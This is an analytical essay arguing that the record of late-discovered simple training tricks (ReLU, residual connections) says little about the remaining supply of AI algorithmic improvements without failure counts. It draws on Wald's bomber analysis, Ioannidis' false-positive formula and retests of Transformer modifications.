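# Survivorship bias in estimating the remaining supply of cheap algorithmic improvements in AI

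## The argument from simple tricks that were found late

An algorithmic improvement in artificial intelligence is a change to how people build or train a model that gives the same performance with less computation, or better performance with the same computation. Some of the most useful improvements are very simple, yet researchers worked without them for years, in a few cases for decades. Several writers infer from this that many more simple improvements remain, and that AI systems doing AI research could find them quickly. That inference is based on the changes that worked. Researchers also tried many changes that failed, mostly without publishing them, and without some idea of how many, it is hard to know what the famous successes are evidence of.

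Most current AI systems are neural networks, which pass numbers through a series of layers that each do simple arithmetic using adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, researchers repeatedly show it examples, calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and make those changes. This method is called gradient descent, and training compute is the total amount of arithmetic it requires.

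*“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes two of the late tricks. The first is to divide the random starting weights by a suitable constant so that values do not grow out of control from layer to layer. The second is to replace the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that networks once applied between layers, with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The sigmoid left many gradients too small to learn from. A third trick, the residual connection, adds a layer's input to its output. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, describes it as "do f(x)+x instead of f(x)".

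### Sizing an improvement

The usual measure of an algorithmic improvement is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach a given performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied this idea to neural networks by holding performance constant and measuring how far the compute required had fallen, as computer scientists had long done for classic problems.

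One example is a public contest to train a small language model, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, to a fixed score for predicting text as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record time fell from the equivalent of 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025. It stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months. The first drop is a speedup of 45/3 = 15 times and the second is 180/140, or about 1.29 times, which multiply to a total of about 19 times. Measured in doublings of speed, the two drops add roughly 3.9 and 0.4, for a total of 4.3.

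The figure of 19 is strictly a gain in time. Some of the contestants' changes, such as a custom 8-bit number format in one part of the model, let the chips do more arithmetic per second but don't reduce the amount of training the model needs, so the compute-equivalent gain in the narrow sense is probably smaller.

Multiplying the gains of separate tricks can also be misleading. The If Anyone Builds It page mentions a later remedy for tiny gradients: taking larger steps when the gradients keep pointing the same way. A network that already uses this remedy presumably gains less from ReLU, since both address the same problem. A trick's gain can also vary with training compute, which makes the trick a scale-dependent improvement.

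People care about the factor because a lab that finds a threefold gain can train as if it had three times the computers, according to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The essay uses the term "effective compute" for the actual training compute multiplied by the gain.

The remaining supply is the total gain still available from improvements that nobody has found or nobody yet uses. Algorithmic overhang is the part of that supply that developers could gain quickly on existing computers. As one example, Aschenbrenner guesses that automated researchers could work out how to train models on the chips that companies now use to serve customers, which he thinks would yield at least ten times more compute.

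Overhang matters most to people who think about takeoff, the passage from AI that can do a human researcher's job to AI far beyond any human. In a software-driven takeoff, AI systems improve AI software, which makes the systems more capable or more numerous, so they make the next improvements faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* calls such accelerating progress a "software intelligence explosion" if it happens without growth in hardware. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, sceptics agree that progress would speed up but expect something to block the loop, perhaps because new algorithms get harder to find or because software gains depend on physical computing resources. A large overhang would leave AI systems many improvements to find before any new chips arrived.

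### The argument in five premises

The argument from late tricks to a large overhang runs like this:

1. Several simple, cheap tricks brought large gains.
2. Researchers could have tried them years earlier.
3. So the search for such tricks has been poor.
4. So many such tricks remain.
5. So a faster searcher would find them quickly.

This argument is a composite. The If Anyone Builds It page comes closest to its first three premises. Yudkowsky and Soares write there that the tricks sound "weirdly simple" for ideas that took decades, and that a field can stumble along without a solution that looks obvious in retrospect. But they draw a different lesson, that AI needs many insights and nobody can count on researchers to find them on time. They don't say how many are left.

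Aschenbrenner calls some of the biggest breakthroughs of the last decade "straightforward and hacky". His examples are residual connections, normalization (rescaling the numbers inside a network) and the correction of a mistake in an influential study of how to scale up models. He uses them to show that AI research is the kind of work AI could take over. For premise 4, he relies mainly on extrapolation, arguing that if efficiency improved 100,000-fold in the last decade, we should probably expect at least another decade of similar gains to be possible. For premise 5, he points to a roughly tenfold speed-up that a few hundred human researchers found in about a year, and says automated researchers will find similar wins "very quickly". He thinks they could plausibly fit a decade of progress into a year.

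A bolder version of the argument holds that any AI, or anyone in a garage, could find huge improvements "by just grasping in the dark a bit". *Have we seen any ReLU instead of sigmoid type improvements*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2024, quotes this claim from an unnamed text. The person asking doubted it and wanted to know whether anyone had seen it happen.

Some people expect large gains for reasons unrelated to past tricks. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a much more compute-efficient kind of AI is still undiscovered, and cites the human brain as proof that it is possible. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* points out that models often train successfully despite mistakes in the code, so an AI that found and fixed those mistakes could speed up training. Aschenbrenner also appeals to biology, and to how rudimentary he finds current methods. These arguments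 may have flaws of their own, but a flaw in the five premises would not weaken them.

The premises face objections unrelated to missing failures. Premise 2 assumes that a trick would have worked if someone had tried it earlier. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest advances historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that some gave little benefit, or even did harm, at small scale. Aschenbrenner offers the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a counterexample, because its inventors trained the original on eight chips in a few days. That is a tiny run by the standards of 2024, but it does little to show that the same experiment was feasible a decade or two earlier. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter challenges premise 4 with a question: if innovations that greatly boost performance without more training compute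 are easy to find, why has nobody found them already? A believer in premise 3 can reply that nobody has looked properly, but that reply depends on whether the late tricks are evidence of a poor search.

### Wald's bombers

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that passed some filter while overlooking those that did not. The standard example comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, the American military saw that returning bombers had most of their holes in the fuselage and planned to put armour there, until the statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the engines, because planes hit in the engines were not coming home.

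Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* examines the evidence for the story about Wald and aircraft armour. Wald did work on aircraft damage at the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, but his memoranda are dry and technical and give no advice about armour. The core of the story has better support. W. Allen Wallis recalled in a memoir of the group that the military was inclined to protect the parts where returning planes showed the most hits, and that Wald's methods started from the fact that hits on vulnerable parts would be underrepresented on those planes.

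The method itself is more useful than the anecdote. In Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of the wartime memoranda, there is a made-up mission of 400 planes. Of these, 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Assume that enemy fire accounts for every loss, and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability *q*, however many it has already taken. Then for every plane that came home with *j* hits, about 1/*q*ʲ planes must have taken *j* hits. These have to add up to the 160 planes that took any hits at all:

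68/*q* + 29/*q*² + 12/*q*³ + 10/*q*⁴ = 160

The solution is *q* ≈ 0.85, so an average hit brings down 15% of planes.

To compare parts of the plane, Wald assumes that each part's share of all hits equals its share of the surface area. The engines make up 26.9% of the area but have 19.3% of the holes on returning planes. Multiplying the ratio of these shares by 0.85, the overall chance of surviving a hit, gives a 0.61 chance of surviving a hit to the engines. The fuselage has 34.6% of the area and 38.6% of the holes, which gives 0.95. So a hit to the engines downs the plane 39% of the time and a hit to the fuselage 5% of the time, even though returning planes have twice as many holes in the fuselage as in the engines.

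Wald's inference relied on two facts that he could not get from the holes in the returning planes. He knew how many planes had taken off, and he could work out how hits were spread across a plane from surface areas, from the dispersion of the guns, or by firing dummy bullets. He said explicitly that the survivors' damage is not enough. Suppose a plane has two areas and every hole on the returning planes is in the first. The returning planes would look the same whether the enemy never hits the second area or every hit there is fatal.

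### Where the bias enters the argument

In AI, the counterpart of a plane that took off is an attempt, meaning one proposed change to how a model is built or trained that someone tested, whether or not they published the result. The hit rate is the share of attempts that succeed by some stated test. The number of successes is the number of attempts times the hit rate. The history of the field gives a rough idea of the number of successes, but not of the other two quantities. This is called the denominator problem, because the number of attempts is the denominator of the hit rate. Wald had a figure of 400 for the planes that took off, but nobody has the equivalent figure for neural networks.

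A historian who lists only the famous tricks cannot tell how many attempts it took to find them. Twenty tricks, a number chosen for illustration, could have come from 200 attempts with a success rate of one in ten, or from 200,000 attempts with a success rate of one in ten thousand. Premise 3 is right if there were only 200 attempts, because hardly anyone was looking. If there were 200,000, people looked very hard and the tricks came late because they are rare.

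Premise 1 is still true, since ReLU and residual connections did help. Not all published successes are solid, though. JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine, reported that researchers who compared 81 methods for trimming neural networks, each supposedly superior, found no clear evidence of improvement over ten years. Survivorship bias undermines the step to premise 3, because writers compiled the list of tricks by looking back at what worked, so the list cannot show that the search was poor. The forum question has the same problem. The poster asked for successes, one reply listed six recent ones, and another commenter judged that most were educated guesses that people then tested. Neither counted the educated guesses that failed.

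Some testimony suggests that failures are common. The If Anyone Builds It page says that researchers often "tried and failed for decades" before finding a simple solution, which sounds more like a hard search than a neglected one. The Epoch AI newsletter essay cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many software innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. Aschenbrenner describes an intern at a leading lab who kept suggesting experiments, and a senior researcher who replied that he could already predict the results. If a supervisor vetoes an idea, it never becomes an attempt. None of these accounts gives numbers, and they would fit a hit rate of one in five about as well as one in a thousand.

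Without premise 3, premise 4 has no support, though it could still be true. A low hit rate is compatible with a large remaining supply if there are enough untested ideas. If one idea in ten thousand works, a hundred million candidates would still contain ten thousand successes.

Premise 5 is more open to doubt, because each attempt uses compute and time. Automated researchers making 100,000 attempts a year would find 10,000 improvements if one attempt in ten succeeded, but only ten if one in 10,000 did. Aschenbrenner answers that they would also search better. He reports that colleagues at AI labs agreed that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the compute used on most projects by a factor of three to ten. If all of that saving went into extra attempts, the ten improvements a year would become at most a hundred.

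## What counts as an attempt and what counts as a success

Two people could report hit rates of one in 14 and one in 300 from the same experiments if they used different tests of success. Someone who replaces ReLU with a new activation function and sees a slightly lower error may count that as a success. A company about to start a months-long training run needs to know that the change still helps at that scale, and far fewer changes pass that test.

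### From idea to adoption

A researcher thinks of a change, tests it privately and publishes it if the result looks good. Another team may then reproduce the gain in the same setup. The change transfers if it still helps in another codebase, task, dataset or model size. Some changes keep helping in very large training runs, and developers adopt some of those. This table uses invented counts to show how much the success rate can vary with what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success.

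| Stage | Changes left | Share of attempts | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought of | 5,000 | – | – |
| Tested, mostly in private | 1,000 | 100% | 20% |
| Looked better in the first test | 73 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Published as an improvement | 60 | 6% | 82% |
| Reproduced | 20 | 2% | 33% |
| Transferred | 10 | 1% | 50% |
| Still useful at large scale | 5 | 0.5% | 50% |
| Widely adopted | 3 | 0.3% | 60% |

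Almost any figure in the last two columns could be called "the hit rate". An untested idea is not an attempt, so the count of attempts starts at 1,000. The 4,000 untested ideas still matter because, if researchers are good at dropping bad ideas, an automated system that tested all 5,000 would have a lower hit rate than they do, even if it found a few more improvements.

In this example, people who retest the changes published in the 60 papers would find that a third hold up. An automated researcher starts from untested ideas, and only 2% of its attempts would lead to a reproducible gain. If it made 100,000 attempts a year, someone who applied the one-third rate to them would expect about 33,000 successes instead of 2,000. Only 500 of those 2,000 would still help at large scale.

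The distinction between reproduction and transfer matches one in *Are We Learning Yet?*, a review by Liao, Taori and colleagues of 107 surveys of evaluation problems in machine learning. In their terms, a result has "internal validity" if it holds on its own dataset and metric, and "external validity" if it carries over to related problems. Even internal validity can be hard to establish. In one comparison they cite, the best of three codebases for the same reinforcement learning algorithm achieved an average reward of nearly 2,000 on a simulated task, while another achieved 500. A team that reimplements a method from its description may therefore fail to reproduce a gain for reasons unrelated to the idea.

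Real changes also don't pass through the stages this neatly. A company can adopt a trick without publishing it. Epoch AI found that some large advances gave little benefit at small scale, so a small-scale first test will reject some of them. The 927 changes that failed the first test in the table probably include real improvements.

### Four biases

Dahl (2026) suspects survivorship bias in a study by Chen, Zhao and Cohan, which compared research ideas from language models with ideas taken from published human papers. The models produced more ideas that simply connect two neighbouring literatures. Dahl accepts that finding but points out that such ideas are easy to think of and that weak ones are easy to reject. Humans may have just as many of them before they discard the weak ones. If so, part or even most of the gap comes from comparing the models' unfiltered ideas with human ideas that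 had already been filtered.

Publication bias is survivorship bias in which the filter is the decision to publish. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 articles that compared machine learning with standard numerical methods for solving the equations of fluid flow. Machine learning won in 76 of them and lost in four. This doesn't prove bias, since machine learning might really be better, so they also randomly sampled 60 articles on a machine learning method that its users already know to be slower than the standard ones. Of the 76 winning articles, 80% mentioned speed or computing requirements in the abstract. Only 8% of the 60 did, and only 12% reported either anywhere in the article. Most of these papers left out the unfavourable comparison, so a failure can go unrecorded even when the paper is published.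 McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence rather than proof, because other differences between the groups could contribute.

A result chosen because it looked best has usually had some luck, so its measured gain is, on average, larger than its true gain. This is called the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates its size for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks. Two of the 173 systems shared the lead with 79.2%, a score the paper estimates is about 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

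The effect is much larger when the test is small. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models write four new versions of their own instructions each round and keep the best one if it beat the current version. After repeated rounds with the same 16 test questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In runs where they also scored every rewrite on the 600 questions, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round were real improvements, depending on the model and task.

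Rewriting instructions doesn't change how anyone builds or trains a model, so these rewrites don't count as attempts in the sense used for training tricks. But an automated researcher that keeps whatever scores better would face the same problem. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not beat the simple rule of keeping the higher scorer over whole runs, which suggests that the winner's curse can badly inflate a reported gain without making the choice of rewrites much worse.

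Liao and colleagues report that a decade of reusing popular large test sets, including those of the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10, led to surprisingly little overfitting. Those two have 10,000 test images each, so chance affects scores on them much less than on a test of 16 questions or even 500.

*Postdiction*, a paper on perception and memory, describes hindsight bias as the tendency to think of outcomes as more foreseeable than they were. This bias can make a trick that was found late look obvious, and the years without it look like negligence. To see how foreseeable results are, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed 25 language researchers 45 pairs of research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote was right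 on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the rate expected from guessing.

With only 45 pairs, the uncertainty is about seven points either way, so the experts may have had some skill. Taking only the best researcher on each topic raised the figure to 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked those researchers by their scores on the same pairs, so the winner's curse inflates it. The study measures only foresight. Measuring hindsight bias would also require asking researchers how predictable the results seemed once they knew them. Still, if experts find it this hard to pick the better of two ideas, it is risky to assume that a trick that looks obvious now was obvious before it was tested.

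### How many positive results are real

Even an unbiased researcher will sometimes mistake noise for an improvement. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for the share of positive results that are real:

share real = *p*(1 − β) / [*p*(1 − β) + α(1 − *p*)]

*p* is the share of tested changes that truly help. β is the chance that the test misses a change that truly helps, so the test's power, 1 − β, is the chance that it finds one. α is the chance that a useless change passes. Ioannidis writes the formula using the odds, *R* = *p*/(1 − *p*), as (1 − β)*R* / (*R* − β*R* + α). Multiplying the top and bottom by 1 − *p* gives the version above.

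Of 1,000 attempts with *p* = 5%, 50 are real improvements, and a test with 50% power detects 25 of them on average. At α = 5%, an average of 47.5 of the 950 useless changes also pass. That makes 72.5 positive results, rounded to 73 in the table, of which 25, or about 34%, are real.

Now suppose that real improvements are ten times rarer, so that *p* is 0.5%. The test finds two or three real improvements and passes about 50 useless changes. The number of positive results falls only from 73 to 52, while the share that are real falls from 34% to about 5%. If nothing worked, 1,000 attempts would still produce 50 positive results. So even someone who knew the number of attempts could not infer the true hit rate from the number of published successes.

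An independent retest removes most of the false positives. If another team retests the 73 positive results with the same power and the same α, about 12.5 of the 25 real improvements pass again, but only 2.4 of the 48 false ones do. The share that are real rises to 12.5/14.9, or 84%. However, only a quarter of the original 50 improvements pass both tests. With 80% power in both rounds, 32 of the 50 pass both, and 93% of the results that pass are real.

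Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out the general case, in which at least *r* of *n* independent studies are positive. They replace 1 − β and α in the formula with the chances that a real and a useless change, respectively, pass at least *r* times out of *n*. Suppose that ten teams independently test the same 1,000 changes. A useless change has a 40% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so about 380 useless changes get at least one positive result, as do nearly all of the 50 real ones. A reader who trusts any single positive result will then be right only 12% of the time. Requiring at least three positive results out of ten raises this to 81%, but the reader then needs to see the failures as well as the successes.

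These calculations assume honest, independent tests. Ioannidis adds a bias term, *u*, for the share of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive anyway. If *u* is 10% in the first example, the share of positive results that are real falls from 34% to 17%. An unfairly weak baseline is one source of this bias. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 articles reporting a win for machine learning had compared it with a weak version of the standard method. When they redid ten of the comparisons with a stronger version, the standard method did better in seven. A retest against the same weak baseline would have confirmed all ten, so a second test adds little if it repeats the first one's mistake.

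In machine learning, α can also be far higher than 5%. Someone who keeps every change that scores above the baseline will keep about half of the changes that do nothing, because noise raises the scores of about half of them. If *p* = 5% and they have a 90% chance of keeping a real improvement, then out of 1,000 changes they would keep 45 real improvements and 475 useless changes, so about 9% of the changes they kept would be real improvements.

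Goodman and Greenland (2007) criticize the formula in a reply that reuses the original title, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. They agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but they find the argument partly circular because, under the model, no study, however good, can provide more than modest evidence. The formula gives a threefold speedup no more weight than a result that barely passes, although noise is much less likely to produce a threefold speedup.

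The model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, a problem that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* discusses. Training tricks vary in how much they help. A change that saves 0.1% of compute is a real improvement but too small to matter, and *p* could be 30% or 1% depending on the smallest gain that counts as a success. A hit rate should therefore specify a minimum gain as well as a stage.

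### Why failures go unrecorded

*Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024), a paper calling for more negative results in machine learning, defines a negative result as a failure to show that a method predicts significantly better than existing ones on relevant problems. By this definition, the 25 real improvements that the test missed in the example are negative results. So even a complete archive of negative results would include some changes that work but did not pass the test.

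Karl and colleagues attribute the missing failures mostly to incentives. Reviewers have trouble judging how much a paper matters, so they use its performance figures as a stand-in. A researcher whose method doesn't beat the best existing one expects a rejection and moves on. Researchers who have to publish regularly also avoid projects that are likely to fail, so some unusual ideas never become attempts. Karl and colleagues admit at the start that they have had papers rejected for uncompetitive results. They name some exceptions, such as workshops for negative results and a well-known 2018 paper by Redmon and Farhadi with a section on what hadn't worked. But an online journal for negative results had seen little activity in recent years.

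Competition probably makes this worse. Karl and colleagues cite a model by Bobtcheff and others in which researchers prefer to publish negative results only if the contest is not winner-takes-all. Companies racing to build the best AI model have a reason to let rivals repeat their mistakes, and these companies presumably made a large share of recent attempts.

Corrections often go unrecorded too. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a conference track for refutations, describes a new optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) whose inventors reported that it beat the standard one. Another researcher found that they had tuned the standard one badly. He said publicly that the field would not value a paper about this, and he documented it only on Twitter. A count based on published papers would still include that optimizer as a success. Schaeffer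 and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes, because little formal evidence exists about what happens to papers after publication.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of failed attempts in machine learning goes unpublished, and the best figures come from other fields. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study by Franco and colleagues in which researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results from a set of government-funded experiments. It also cites a psychology study by Scheel and colleagues, which found that 96% of results were positive in ordinary papers but only 44% were in registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the outcome.

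If registered reports and ordinary papers tested equally good ideas, and every positive result was genuine and published, 96 positive results in ordinary papers would imply about 122 null results, only four of which were published. Those are strong assumptions, and registered reports may well attract more doubtful hypotheses. There is only a hint of something similar in machine learning. McGreivy and Hakim sampled 232 abstracts that reported experimental results on using machine learning to solve equations, and found that 220 reported only positive results, 12 reported a mixture and none reported only negative results.

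The gap in the record also affects automated researchers, which learn about research largely from written reports. Lee's *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that publication bias carries over into their training data, which therefore includes too few failed experiments. Lee expects models trained on this data to overestimate the chance that an experiment succeeds, and proposes testing this on clinical trials, but gives no results.

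Wen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on this. Leading language models of early 2025 did no better than chance at picking the better of two ideas. After training on 6,000 pairs with known outcomes, one of them, GPT-4.1, picked correctly in 77% of the full set of 1,585 test pairs. Their system scored 63.6% on a separate set built from 35 unpublished ideas. A model can evidently learn something from comparisons that include the ideas that lost. Published papers contain some losing ideas, usually as baselines, but companies have private logs of their own failures and could probably train better predictors on them.

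### Hard cases

Some changes help only after retuning. A new optimizer might do worse than the old one at the usual learning rate (the size of each training step) but better at a different one. It seems fair to count this as a success if the old optimizer was tuned just as thoroughly, but often it wasn't. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes work by Melis and colleagues, who found that better tuning explained most of a series of published gains that researchers had credited to new network designs. With equal tuning, a design almost unchanged since 1997 performed best.

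Retuning also makes attempts harder to count. A change tested at 40 settings is one attempt, since it is one proposed change, but it uses the compute of 40 runs and has 40 chances to pass by luck. If the runs were independent and α was 5%, a useless change would pass at least once 87% of the time. Nearby settings tend to give similar results, so the real figure would be lower. A failure without retuning is only weak evidence that a change is useless. Critics of publishing negative results make this point, and Karl and colleagues answer that bad tuning can just as easily produce a false success. Both points are right, so a hit rate must be reported with the tuning budgets for the new method and the baseline.

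Other changes improve stability without making a successful run more efficient. Suppose one training run in five breaks down at the end and has to start again, and a trick prevents this. Comparing only finished runs would show a compute-equivalent gain of 1, meaning no gain. But without the trick a developer needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 runs on average to get one finished model, so the trick cuts the expected compute by a factor of 1.25. If runs break down halfway through instead, the factor is about 1.13. If a network would never train without the trick, as can happen with badly scaled starting weights, the factor has no finite value, because no amount of compute gets the old method to the same performance. A count of successes can include all of these if it measures the compute needed to get a working model, including compute used in failed runs.

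Some changes work only in combination. If A and B each do nothing alone but help together, a researcher who tests A, B and the pair has one success in three attempts, a hit rate of 33%, while one who tests only the pair makes the same finding with a hit rate of 100%. Papers often present several changes at once, and *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* criticizes many of them for omitting ablations, experiments that remove one change at a time to see which ones matter. Sometimes a single change is responsible for the whole gain, and without ablations the paper looks like several successes when it contains one success and a few unidentified failures.

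Combining changes can also make old methods competitive again. Liao and colleagues report that in 2018 a collection of small tricks raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image network, by four percentage points, enough to overtake newer designs that were supposedly better. So a recorded failure shows only that a change failed in one particular setup. Twenty changes that failed alone can form 190 pairs, and the 20 failures give little information about how those pairs would perform.

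## How published changes fared when others retested them

Nobody can recover all the failures that researchers never wrote up, but at least two teams have rebuilt dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one codebase and reported every result. Their success rates cover only changes that had already looked good enough to publish, so the rate for everything researchers try is presumably lower.

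### Fifty-one variants at Google

By 2021, researchers had proposed many changes to the Transformer, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Fedus and colleagues investigated why. They rebuilt more than 40 of the changes in the code behind Google's T5 model and compared each with a baseline model of 223 million weights.

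The researchers first trained each model to fill in missing stretches of web text, using about 34 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then trained it further on three tasks: language understanding, summarization, and answering questions from memory. Separately, they trained each design from scratch to translate English into German. They kept training settings, such as the learning rate, the same for almost every change. With a few exceptions, they also kept either the number of weights or the amount of arithmetic about equal. To measure noise, they trained each design five times for an eighth of the full length. The baseline's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, varied by only about 0.005 around an average of 2.182.

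Most of the changes did not help. The main results cover 51 variants, several of which are versions of the same idea. Fifteen of them (29%) finished with a lower loss than the baseline, and only six (12%) also beat it on all four tasks. Two of those six, the mixture of experts and the Switch Transformer, have far more weights but use only some of them on each token. The other four (8%) need no extra weights. Three are closely related activation functions, and the fourth is RMS normalization, a simpler and faster way to rescale the numbers inside the network.

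Narang and colleagues sorted the changes that helped into three groups: minor changes, such as a new activation function; changes that made the model bigger or slower; and changes developed in the same codebase used for the retests. The last group suggests that a change's benefit can depend on details of the code it was developed in. But mixture of experts, which belongs to that group, is now common in large models built elsewhere, so some of these gains did transfer.

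The other successes have also lasted. SwiGLU (one of the three activation functions) and RMS normalization are part of the standard design that later researchers use as a baseline. The failures include the Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search. Its final loss was 1.863, against 1.838 for the baseline.

A coding mistake could make a good idea look bad. To guard against this, Narang and colleagues asked the creators of 12 techniques to review the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct. That is reassuring about those six techniques, but most of the others had no outside check.

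### Nineteen newer changes

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with newer changes and larger models (*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, 2026). They count 20 modifications, but one is the baseline, so they tested 19 changes. Ten alter attention, the part of a Transformer that sets how much each token draws on each earlier one. Four alter the residual connections, and the other five alter the normalization or the activation function.

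They trained a model of 1.2 billion weights with each change, using the same 23 billion tokens and settings. The amount of arithmetic per step stayed within 0.13% of the baseline's. They measured success by average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

Zhao and colleagues preferred these tests to the loss because accuracy can fall sharply when the loss barely rises. Sigmoid attention, which replaces the usual way of weighting tokens, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy by 16 points. They attribute much of this drop to a test that asks for the last word of a passage, where accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero. But they also report that accuracy on each of the other 11 tests fell by 3 to 8 points. Together, these drops would lower the average by at most 11 points, not 16.

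To measure noise, they trained the baseline three times from different random seeds. The runs scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, averaging 48.29% with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. They counted a change as nominally better or worse if it scored more than two standard deviations from that mean. Six changes were better, six were worse, and seven showed no clear difference.

When 19 changes are tested, some could appear to help by chance, so Zhao and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the change does nothing.) Two improvements still had p-values below 0.05 after the correction. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalization steps, gained 0.7.

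They then trained some of the designs with 3 billion weights. HybridNorm broke down early in training with all three seeds. Softpick trained normally and beat the baseline. The table shows these results beside the earlier ones.

| Retest | Test of success | Successes | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues | Lower final loss | 15 of 51 | 29% |
| | Also better on all four tasks | 6 of 51 | 12% |
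| | Also no extra weights | 4 of 51 | 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Nominally better at 1.2 billion weights | 6 of 19 | 32% |
| | Also passed the correction for 19 tests | 2 of 19 | 11% |
| | Also trained stably at 3 billion | 1 of 19 | 5% |

The two sets of rates look alike partly by coincidence, because the tests of success differ. In both sets, the hit rate under the strictest test is between a sixth and a quarter of the rate under the loosest.

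### Noise estimated from three runs

The p-values behind the 11% are calculated as if the standard deviation of 0.21 points were exact. That estimate comes from only three runs, and the true value could easily be twice as large. A t-test allows for this uncertainty.

HybridNorm had a single run at 1.2 billion weights, 3.19 standard deviations above the baseline's mean. Both that run and the mean are noisy, so the right figure is *t* = 3.19/√(1 + 1/3) ≈ 2.76. With three baseline runs there are two degrees of freedom, and the p-value is

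1 − *t*/√(*t*² + 2) ≈ 0.11

This isn't significant even before correcting for 19 tests.

The evidence for Softpick is better, because Zhao and colleagues trained it three times. Their t-test gives a p-value of 0.0053, which becomes about 0.10 when multiplied by 19, so Softpick's result isn't significant after the correction either. But this test is probably too strict. They also trained a third design, QK-Norm, three times, and if all three designs are equally noisy, the nine runs together give a standard deviation of about 0.17 points with six degrees of freedom. Softpick's corrected p-value then falls to about 0.01, while HybridNorm's is about 0.25. Softpick's later runs also scored about as well as its first, so the winner's curse is an unlikely explanation. Softpick probably did help at this size, but it's unclear whether HybridNorm did.

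By the same arithmetic, if the noise were known exactly, a useless change would score more than two standard deviations above the baseline about 2% of the time. With the noise estimated from three runs, and only one run of the new design, the rate is 11%, so α in the false-positive formula is much higher here than the nominal figure. Nineteen useless changes would then produce on average about two nominal improvements, and about one that passes the correction as Zhao and colleagues applied it. They found six nominal improvements and two that passed, which is more than luck alone would usually produce.

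The noise estimate may also leave out variation from the order of the training data. According to the main text, each seed changed both the starting weights and the data order, but according to an appendix, the order stayed fixed.

### Seven out of seven at 3 billion weights

Zhao and colleagues tried 12 of the 19 changes at 3 billion weights. Three, including HybridNorm, broke down in training. Two that had done very badly at the smaller size did so again. The other seven, which were five nominal improvements and two combinations of changes that had scored slightly above the baseline, all beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points.

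This could mean that many of the changes have small but real benefits, which the test at 1.2 billion weights was too strict to detect. Suppose a change truly adds 0.4 points, about two standard deviations. A single run would pass the corrected threshold only about one time in five, even if the noise were known exactly. On this reading, at least seven of the 19 changes work, a hit rate of at least 37%.

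Or the baseline may have done badly by chance. Zhao and colleagues trained it only once at this size, and all seven comparisons use that one run. If none of the seven changes had any effect, the baseline would still come last among the eight runs one time in eight. Seven wins out of seven are therefore much weaker evidence here than they would be from seven independent comparisons.

The size of the gaps is harder to attribute to luck. The seven scores lie within 0.75 points of one another, and the lowest is more than 0.9 points above the baseline. Nobody has measured the noise between runs at 3 billion weights, but if it is about the same as at 1.2 billion, the baseline score would have to be more than four standard deviations too low for luck to explain the gaps.

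Both explanations could be partly right. The seven changes gained an average of 0.5 points at the smaller size and 1.2 at the larger, and each gained more at the larger size. A baseline run at the larger size that came out 0.7 points too low would produce this pattern even if the true gains hadn't changed. So would true gains that grow with size. Two more baseline runs, at about three days each, would help a lot to distinguish these explanations.

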